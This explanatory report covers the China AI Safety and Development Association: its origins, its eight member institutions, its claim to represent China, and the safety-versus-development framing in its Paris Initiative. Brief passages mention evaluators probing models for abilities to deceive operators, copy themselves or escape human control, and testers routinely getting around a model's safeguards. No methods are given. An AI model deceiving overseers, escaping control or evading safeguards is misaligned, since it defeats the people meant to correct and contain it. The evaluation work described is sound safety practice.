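# CnAISDA's stated aims and mandate for international AI safety dialogue

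## What CnAISDA is and why China wanted a counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that work on AI. It debuted in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit, and its leaders describe it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Since late 2023, several governments had set up such institutes and linked them in an international network. China had no such institute and was not part of the network, although its representatives had attended both of the earlier summits from which the network grew.

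### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI and tries to reduce them. The British and American governments announced the first two, one each, in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set the British body three tasks: to test advanced AI systems, to carry out basic safety research, and to pass information between government, companies, researchers and foreign partners. Testing came first and covered four areas. Staff would check whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, and what harm it might do in society through bias or manipulation. They would also try to break its safeguards and look for abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that might let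 it escape human control. The institute is not a regulator and does not declare any system safe. The company that built a model decides whether to release it.

In an early case, TIME reported, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic, before its release and shared findings in November 2024. They measured its biological and cyber capabilities and its skill at software tasks, and both found that testers could routinely get around its safeguards.

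The American institute focused more on standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. It was to partner with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations", a phrase that did not obviously include China.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British and American institutes with the one Japan founded in February 2024. All three were technical government institutions with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office acts as the EU's safety institute abroad, although it regulates the whole European market. Budgets also differed. Britain's institute had about £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024/2025.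 China therefore had no fixed template to copy.

Britain's institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, keeping many of its functions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of CnAISDA (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

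### From Bletchley to San Francisco

China attended the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley in 2023, although some US officials had reportedly opposed inviting it. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led its delegation. The UK government (2023) announced on 1 November that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union had reached an agreement there. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

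The network that followed was narrower. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which they stated a shared ambition to build an international network "among key partners". China had representatives in Seoul but was not a party to this statement. (A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign a separate set of voluntary safety commitments for AI developers.)

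Six months later, on 21 November 2024, the network held its first meeting in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to work together on research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and bringing in countries from every region. China was not a member, though some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting as individuals.

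Nobody has publicly explained why. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reports what observers were guessing in private and presents it as conjecture. Bureaucratic friction, or the lack of a precedent for this kind of body, may have kept China from founding an institute in time. The organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

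DigiChina thinks China was left out at least partly because it had no institute. That can hardly be the full explanation, because Kenya and Australia had no institute either and both were invited. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written by Elmgren and Guest in the week of the San Francisco meeting, pointed this out. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement either. This makes the guess about like-minded partners somewhat more plausible, as does a recorded address to the meeting in which the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road". None of this is evidence that anyone decided to exclude China.

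China also had reason to hesitate. Elmgren and Guest thought that a government that wanted to lead on AI governance might dislike following a trend that Britain and the United States had started. They also gave two reasons for China to want an institute. Without one, foreign officials had to work out for themselves which Chinese organisations were influential, and might spend their time on the wrong ones. And although China prefers to handle AI governance through the United Nations, it had shown that it also wanted to take part in smaller, Western-led forums.

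Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, describe two motives for creating CnAISDA. A small group of well-connected Chinese experts was worried about catastrophic risks from AI and wanted an official channel to foreign counterparts. Singer and colleagues think the leadership supported the effort mainly because it wanted China to take part in the global conversation. They inferred the leadership's motive, since the authorities have not published their reasons.

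CnAISDA's launch did not soon change the network's membership. In December 2025, when the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* listed the same ten members, which did not include China.

### How the Chinese network took shape

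The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to remarks by Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk. In July, two senior figures from Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for an institute that could join the growing international network.

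That same month the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in a passage on threats to public safety. The decision did not specify which risks the system would address. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a provincial official, writing in the *People's Daily*, called for research on frontier safety technology and on keeping large general-purpose models under control. Many observers took the decision as a hint that China would set up an institute to test models domestically. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a Carnegie team's October 2025 article in AI Frontiers, describes CnAISDA, the body that emerged, as closer to a platform for engagement with foreigners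 than to a system of supervision.

Meanwhile, several groups were seeking to become China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Shanghai launched a local safety institute in July 2024. Beijing followed in September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted the British institute for a meeting in October. Its head, Zeng Yi, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. Araujo and colleagues saw little government involvement in that network and could not tell whether its participants would have done the listed projects anyway. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned another body, a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". A website with the matching Chinese name appeared at about the same time, but it named no people or organisations. Experts in Beijing were still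 telling DigiChina in early November that the official counterpart had not been announced.

CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. DigiChina had found its website in the first week of that month. On 12 February, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University published an account of the event, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Neither of the two city institutes was on the list of members.

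Singer and colleagues explain the choice of a coalition by saying it spared the government from naming a winner among these rivals. Canada, France and India had already spread the job across existing organisations, and Elmgren and Guest had mentioned a consortium as one likely outcome for China three months before the launch.

### Members and leading figures

CnAISDA's membership has been stable. DigiChina copied a list of eight institutions from the website in February 2025, and the same eight appear in the description that Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance attached to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a report of a July 2026 event. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, groups them into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories,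 and government think tanks. Much of the information below on their safety work comes from *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey by Elmgren and Guest.

- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is the hub. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both there.
- Peking University has a laboratory, under Yang Yaodong, that works on aligning AI systems with human values.
- The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state research institute and Zeng Yi's academic home.
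- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) develops advanced AI and brings Chinese and foreign safety researchers together at its yearly conference. The US government put it on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in March 2025.
- The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
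- The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is a state-backed laboratory under Andrew Yao's leadership, and it helped to organise the Paris launch.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It tests AI models and has a leading role in the country's AI industry alliance.
- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) sits under the same ministry, does research for government and gives operational support to industry bodies, including the semiconductor association.

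CCID's inclusion is surprising because it had little to do with AI safety before 2025. Singer and colleagues can only guess at its purpose. It may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or it may represent the development side among members mostly interested in safety. The members do the listed testing work under their own names. CnAISDA itself does not test models and appears to have few resources of its own.

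Four people recur in accounts of how the network came about. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and has warned that humanity could be "eliminated" if it does nothing about advanced AI. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and introduced CnAISDA in Paris. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. The World Internet Conference (2026) identified him as dean of the Beijing institute in March 2026, so the local body has continued alongside the national one. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who heads a security studies centre at Tsinghua, has been the network's most prominent public advocate, but its website did not list her when Singer and colleagues checked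 in 2025.

DigiChina had counted ten "experts" on the site at the time of the launch. It gave no roles for them and named no director.

### The name

The body's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The final word, *wangluo* ("network"), has never changed. "Association" appears only in English, and not consistently. Fu Ying, for example, wrote "Network" in a newspaper article about the launch. The Carnegie paper suggests that the translators may have wanted to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The English name also puts "safety" before "development", reversing the Chinese order, though Tsinghua's account of the launch uses both orders on one page.

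The word *anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". It is the second half of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and it is loaded in official language because Xi Jinping regularly speaks of balancing development and *anquan*. In the context of the international summits, it clearly means AI safety as foreigners use the phrase, but it can mean something else within China. CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's international AI safety community had formed, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out *anquan* assessments mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of their models' output.

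## Who CnAISDA says it speaks for, and what backs the claim

Since its first week, CnAISDA has claimed to represent China in dealings with AI safety institutes abroad. DigiChina copied the earliest version of the claim from the network's website in February 2025. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University published another that month in its account of the Paris launch, and a newer one in July 2026. In between, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, looked at the website's "About Us" page on 1 April 2026. A memo it published that July, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), quotes one sentence from the page. (The memo dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late.)

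| Date | Text | On representing China | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | Website, copied by DigiChina | "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutions worldwide | A list of members and experts |
| 12 February 2025 | Tsinghua institute, including Xue Lan's remarks | "representing the Chinese side" with safety institutes around the world | "China's equivalent" of a safety institute; support from the Chinese government |
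| April 2026 | "About Us" page, quoted by MIRI | Not in the quoted sentence | AI governance is "vital to the future of humanity" and needs all countries |
| 22 July 2026 | Tsinghua institute | "Representing China" in exchanges with safety institutions around the world | Research on frontier safety evaluation; development of safety standards |

CnAISDA's claim to represent China hardly changed in almost a year and a half. The newest text adds that CnAISDA will "continue" to research how to evaluate frontier AI and to promote safety standards, although neither task appears in the descriptions from February 2025.

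The July 2026 text also omits the description of CnAISDA as China's equivalent of a safety institute and any mention of government support. It says that universities, research institutions and think tanks jointly "initiated" the network. These omissions are not necessarily a retreat, since the text is only a news item about a workshop and still claims that CnAISDA represents China. Both Tsinghua texts come from Xue Lan's institute, so they show how CnAISDA's leaders present it but cannot confirm that anyone else agrees.

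### Government backing

The clearest sign of official approval came in July 2025, at a session CnAISDA organised at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that several institutions had set up the network "with the support of the government". This was the first public confirmation by an official, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Until then, the assurance had come from CnAISDA's own side, in the Tsinghua account of the launch and in Fu Ying's newspaper article.

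Huo's phrase doesn't specify which department gave the support or what the support was. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had asked which department was the sponsor, because the answer would give a clue to which departments were gaining influence over AI regulation in China. The internet regulator and the ministries of science and of industry had all helped to shape the country's AI rules, but Singer and colleagues thought the planning commission might be the sponsor because it had recently taken a larger part in AI governance. Huo's appearance is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it.

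At the launch, Xue Lan presented CnAISDA as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government had issued in 2023. This connects the network to state policy but does not show that the state decided to create it, and no founding order is publicly known.

CnAISDA's legal form is equally unclear. In February 2025 DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a formal government office, although some of its members sit under ministries and the state supervises all of them. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by a newsletter writer who attended side events there, is more sceptical. It calls CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, "not even a concrete organization". The writer thought this might be because Chinese institutions working on AI safety lacked unified leadership. The government might also not have decided on its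 approach, or might have preferred to leave things as they were.

"Support" is a weaker word than "mandate", and it does not show that CnAISDA can commit the government to anything or instruct its own members. But it does make it very unlikely that CnAISDA is a purely private initiative. CAICT and CCID would hardly have kept their names on a body that claims to represent China if the industry ministry above them objected. Singer and colleagues also judged the leaders' claims of government support credible but found the exact relationship unclear.

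### Staff and money

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. By comparison, the British institute had more than 100 full-time employees. The same three researchers repeated the finding in an October 2025 update in AI Frontiers, so the second article is not independent confirmation. They added that CnAISDA still had no website in Chinese, which is odd for a Chinese public body, though less so for one that deals mainly with foreigners.

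Nobody appears to have published a newer assessment, and the October finding is now more than a year old. Three Tsinghua centres and a fourth institution co-hosted CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026, and a Tsinghua institute published the account. A network without staff would probably organise an event this way, but one with a small office might too, so the workshop is only weak evidence of whether CnAISDA has staff.

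### A voice abroad, with no testing role at home

Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. They saw few signs that it would test models or do other governance work inside China.

Part of their case is that CnAISDA launched abroad, on the margins of an international summit, and that its leaders described it to foreign audiences in terms those audiences already knew. The British and American institutes also deal with foreign counterparts, but at home they test models and study methods such as "safety cases", in which a developer sets out a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. CnAISDA had no comparable work of its own. Three of its members, CAICT, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and BAAI, had done substantial evaluation work, but as separate institutions, and Singer and colleagues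 sometimes found the quality of that work hard to judge.

They also explained why this arrangement might suit the leadership. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the government emphasized AI even more as a source of economic growth. A domestic testing body could lead to binding requirements that slowed Chinese developers down, while an outward-facing network lets China join the safety discussion without that risk. This is an inference about motive, but the Geopolitechs writer described CnAISDA's function in much the same way. He or she expected it to mainly conduct dialogue for now, and thought any role in testing models would depend on China's complex regulatory system and was unlikely in the short term.

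The July 2026 description complicates this reading a little, because CnAISDA now says it does evaluation research. But research on methods is different from examining a company's model before release, and at the July workshop Andrew Yao presented new benchmarks and automated evaluation tools as the work of a Tsinghua team. The AI Frontiers article argues that a real testing role would be stronger evidence that China's leaders are concerned about frontier risks.

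Singer and colleagues also describe CnAISDA as a coalition that advises the government, and suggest that its experts may be influencing the leadership. They point to an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The session is not good evidence of CnAISDA's influence, though its timing is suggestive. Concordia AI identifies the expert who briefed the Politburo as Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a university that is not a CnAISDA member. People from the network may have had influence by some other route.

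### The case for a single contact point

CnAISDA can be useful even without a laboratory or budget. Singer and colleagues argue that a clear "docking point" could make international coordination easier even if CnAISDA adds no new capacity. It would spare foreign institutes the guesswork that Elmgren and Guest described before the launch. A recognised national body would also give Chinese researchers institutional standing, whereas they could take part in the 2024 San Francisco meeting only as individuals.

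Geopolitechs considers the network's significance questionable unless it adds an agenda, authority and resources to its shared name. How much it needs these depends on the task. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. Xiao (2026) explains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that companies, universities and specialist communities hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis.

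CnAISDA is mostly on the expert side of that gap. This may be all a foreign institute needs for an exchange about benchmarks. In an emergency, however, whoever answers the phone must be able to get a decision from the government. For emergencies, Xiao recommends designated contact points between the relevant agencies as a first step. The article does not mention CnAISDA, although Xiao's centre had co-hosted the network's workshop less than two months earlier.

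### Standing with foreign institutes

The international network of safety institutes has continued under its new name, without China. In December 2025, the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate the group. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, and a British account of the meeting, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), still lists the original ten members.

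In Seoul the network also completed its first joint guidance for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full ability so that tests do not understate it. CnAISDA added similar subjects to its self-description the same month. It is not publicly known whether CnAISDA has asked to join the network.

Some Chinese experts see the exclusion as deliberate. Geopolitechs reports a view from the Chinese delegation in Paris that the network, under the Biden administration, was meant to standardise model testing within the West and so create a de facto regulatory framework without China. The worry was that China might respond with its own standards, splitting AI governance into blocs, as had happened with internet and data governance.

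CnAISDA has attracted foreign interest, but the published accounts give little sign of formal partnership. The Tsinghua report on the Paris launch lists participants from foreign universities, think tanks such as Brookings, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but no foreign safety institute. In July 2026 the workshop drew conference delegates from countries including Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. The Tsinghua institute did not name a foreign safety institute there either.

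Singer and colleagues saw Britain and Singapore as the most promising partners. The British institute had already reached out to individual Chinese organisations, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Technical methods can also cross borders without formal ties. The AI Frontiers article notes that the Shanghai laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, in its own study of frontier risks.

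In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in working with CnAISDA. The Trump administration preferred to talk about AI's opportunities, and American policymakers feared that technical cooperation might improve Chinese capabilities with military uses. Members of Congress had proposed restricting joint AI research with China.

BAAI's place on the Entity List adds a legal problem. Organisations under US jurisdiction may not trade with a listed body or transfer technology to it. The rule allows non-commercial contact, so an American researcher could still attend a meeting with BAAI staff. But the AI Frontiers article points out that the line between permitted and prohibited contact is unclear for a subject as technical as AI, and predicts that the listing will discourage contact that the law allows. The listing covers BAAI, not CnAISDA as a whole, but an American institute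 that wanted to work with the full network would have to account for the restrictions on one of its most internationally connected members.

### Other channels through which China speaks

China has other channels for AI dialogue besides CnAISDA. The Foreign Ministry has its own Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke at a meeting in Xi'an alongside the deputy head of the United Nations, according to a Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs notice of August 2026. Universities also run unofficial talks. Xiao's centre at Tsinghua reported on one such meeting under its own name in *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai that November to discuss how to rank AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control".

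The US and Chinese governments last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, Xiao writes. Two years later, Donald Trump visited Beijing, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a new one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Beijing still had to decide which ministry officials would take part.

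The first session took place in New York on 20 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the session as part of the two countries' existing trade consultations.

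Bessent also proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports analysts' reactions. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua security centre thought the system could help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, even between governments that distrust each other. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively and noted that it did not include private companies. In an earlier crisis, in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

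Xinhua's news flash *Urgent* (2026) announced that, less than a week after the New York session, the governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel.

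China has also created a forum for a much larger group of countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, partly to spread the benefits of AI and narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. No public account mentions a role for CnAISDA in the new organisation or in the government dialogue with the United States.

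## The stated aims, and how they weigh safety against development

CnAISDA set out its aims most fully in the "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development" (the Paris Initiative), a text it shared at its Paris launch in February 2025. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025), a trade news report from the following day, attributed the text to a "semi-governmental" organisation. Singer and colleagues reprint the initiative in English and Chinese.

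In a short preamble, CnAISDA notes that many countries have set up AI safety bodies to speed up "evaluation, research, and standard setting". Singer and colleagues see a parallel with the British institute's founding tasks, but it is a loose one, since Britain had asked its institute to exchange information, not to set standards. None of the six proposals that follow has a deadline, a budget or a measure of success, and the only existing organisation they mention is the United Nations.

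### The six proposals

CnAISDA's stated aims begin with a global framework for governing AI safety. Consultation would center on the UN, while safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice, which would give CnAISDA a role alongside the UN. The framework is also meant to keep the international community informed about the most advanced AI systems and able to stop dangerous ones from spreading or operating. This would require someone to have access to companies' unreleased models and the authority to shut models down, but CnAISDA doesn't say who would have either.

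The second proposal, on misuse, calls on the international community to combat disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion, and to keep terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from using AI. It assigns no task to police forces or regulators, and it doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, two of the British institute's first concerns. Countries would cooperate within "local legal systems", so each government could presumably keep its own definition of disinformation.

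On catastrophic risk, CnAISDA aims for scientists and governments to agree on "red lines", things that AI must never do or be allowed to do, and to set early warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human survival. A threshold is a level set in advance that triggers alarm, such as a score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. CnAISDA also encourages governments to spend more on safety research, without naming a sum. The AI Frontiers article says the document "establishes" thresholds, but the document contains none. Even so, addressing catastrophic risk sets CnAISDA apart from some of its newer counterparts. Singer and colleagues note that when France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither country discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

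The fourth proposal asks research institutions, companies and governments to share information about safety standards, regulation and technical research, and asks standards organisations to work together. CnAISDA calls this mechanism "transparent and accountable" but doesn't propose anything that participants would have to disclose or anyone they would answer to.

Governments get the longest list of tasks under technical safeguards. They are to make AI safer and easier to control, set up international research networks, draw up scientific plans, appoint expert panels to identify and assess risks, and promote the exchange of research and tools. CnAISDA doesn't specify who would choose the experts or how their work would differ from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi, one of CnAISDA's experts, sat on that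 report's advisory panel.

Finally, CnAISDA urges countries that lead in AI to help others build the capacity to govern it. They could do so through infrastructure, international platforms for training and cooperation, shared facilities for safety testing, and policy exchanges. China would presumably be one of the leading countries, though the proposal names none.

The last three proposals involve sharing research through common standards, research networks, expert panels, tools and testing platforms. CnAISDA doesn't ask anyone to share test results for a particular model or reports of accidents. It also doesn't mention the American worry that such exchanges could strengthen a rival. CnAISDA gives itself no task, unlike the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in its July 2026 statement.

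Much of the language matches official Chinese text. The Paris Initiative opens with the same English sentence as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and borrows its list of terrorists, extremists and criminal groups. Neither text sets deadlines, so their absence may reflect the genre more than CnAISDA's own aims. The differences are more informative. CnAISDA left out the ministry's objections to "exclusive groups" and to disruption of the AI supply chain, as well as its call for open-source AI. It added safety institutes, red lines, dangerous models and existential risk. The ministry had asked for AI to stay under human control and for tests based on levels of risk, but it had not mentioned catastrophe.

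### The English and Chinese versions

The two versions of the Paris Initiative mostly match. The table lists the differences that could affect a reader's understanding, with the Chinese translated literally.

| Passage | English | Chinese | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble: what countries want to cooperate on | AI safety and governance | AI development and safety governance | More than translation: only the Chinese has "development" |
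| Preamble: kinds of safety body | Institutes and associations | Institutes and research networks | Each version echoes CnAISDA's name in that language |
| Misuse | Manipulation of public opinion, and disinformation | Making and spreading false information | The English adds a phrase from the ministry's 2023 text |
| Catastrophic risk | Set early warning thresholds | Give early warning | Possibly a translator's gloss, but it changes the request |
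| Expert panels | Identify and assess risks | Identify risks, test and evaluate | Probably translation alone |
| Help for developing countries | AI governance capabilities | AI safety governance capabilities | Possibly a slip: only the Chinese has "safety" |

The difference over thresholds matters most. Experts can give an early warning whenever a system worries them, but a threshold requires them to agree beforehand on what to measure and how much is too much, which is harder and leaves less room for discretion afterwards. It is not clear which version came first, so someone may have added the word in English or dropped it in Chinese. Either way, anyone who cites CnAISDA as a supporter of thresholds is relying on the English text.

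The word "development" in the Chinese preamble could be a sign that CnAISDA presents itself differently at home, but the final proposal differs in the opposite direction, because only the Chinese version specifies safety there. In the passage on technical safeguards, the English switches to "security research". This is only a matter of translation, because the Chinese uses *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, throughout.

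### Equal emphasis on development and security

Chinese policy's standard formula for weighing the two goals is "equal emphasis on development and security". It appears in Article 3 of the central government's July 2023 rules on chatbots and similar services, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The same article provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision.

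In this case, equal emphasis meant lighter rules than those in the draft the internet regulator had published in April 2023. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final rules more tolerant of immature services and more encouraging of innovation. The Japanese legal scholar Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, likewise describes a sudden turn away from the control-heavy draft. Singer and colleagues link the change to the leadership's wish to stimulate growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

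The rules also address far fewer dangers than the Paris Initiative does. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could build a dangerous system for its own use without being covered. They require security assessments only for services that might influence public opinion or mobilise people.

Giving safety and development equal emphasis doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, offered an answer during the discussion at CnAISDA's launch. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, he argued that attention to security should create good conditions for innovation and development, and should not become an excuse for sacrificing development. He was not arguing against regulation, since earlier in the event he had listed what a Chinese AI law would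 need, including risk management, transparency and compensation for damage.

Shen's argument works well where safety and commercial success go together, for instance where customers avoid a product they don't trust. It is less useful when the safe course is to delay or abandon a model that would make money. CnAISDA's first proposal, which calls for stopping dangerous models from operating, addresses that situation. However, Shen was speaking about Chinese lawmaking, and his answer is not an agreed CnAISDA position.

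In practice, development has usually come first. The AI Frontiers article concluded in October 2025 that frontier safety was a secondary priority in China's policy at home and abroad. It cited the government's plans to spread the use of AI to other countries.

Safety appears to have gained priority since then. Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and several specialists assessed the speech in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, said it contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, noted that he gave prominence to AI's risks and the need for early warning, whereas leaders used to leave safety to the end. Lu wasn't sure whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Arcesati doubted that the leadership was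 worried about the same problem as foreign safety researchers, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

### The order of the words in the name

CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development before safety, and its English name does the reverse. Singer and colleagues suggest that the difference may be meant to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the main focus at home.

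The word order of the Chinese name can be explained without a theory about domestic audiences, because Chinese officials habitually put development first. The Cyberspace Administration of China's generative AI rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), use the formula 发展和安全并重, with development (发展) before *anquan* (安全). China's contribution to a UN commission on science and technology (November 2025) contains the same phrase. DigiChina also found it unsurprising that a Chinese institution would have both goals, because Xi so often speaks of balancing them.

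The English name is harder to explain this way, because official translations normally keep the Chinese order. The foreign ministry's English text has "development and security". Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi's representative on the day of the launch, and Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) translated his offer as one to "promote development, safeguard security". CnAISDA's English name instead puts safety first, probably so that people familiar with AI safety institutes would recognise what it was.

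If this was a deliberate message, CnAISDA's supporters did not stick to it very carefully. Fu Ying spoke on a panel in Paris the day before the launch. The English account of her remarks, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025), puts safety first in the name. But the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she called it the "AI Development and Safety Network". According to the BBC, she explained the choice of "Network" by saying that there were already plenty of institutes and that this wording emphasised collaboration.

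Singer and colleagues are probably right that a foreign audience influenced the English name. Their inference about the Chinese name is weaker, because CnAISDA had an English-only website and so was making little effort to address the Chinese public. Officials would see the Chinese name, but they would expect the standard order anyway.

### Fu Ying's article and the dispute over open source

The *South China Morning Post* published Fu's panel remarks as an article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), on 12 February 2025. Fu gives a personal view in the first person, and CnAISDA did not issue the article as its own statement.

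Fu describes two levels of concern about AI safety in China. The first is about applications already spreading through finance, healthcare and city management, and the second is about future risks. For the first, she says the government tries to balance encouraging innovation against reducing risk. She was blunter on stage, saying that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems", according to the BBC.

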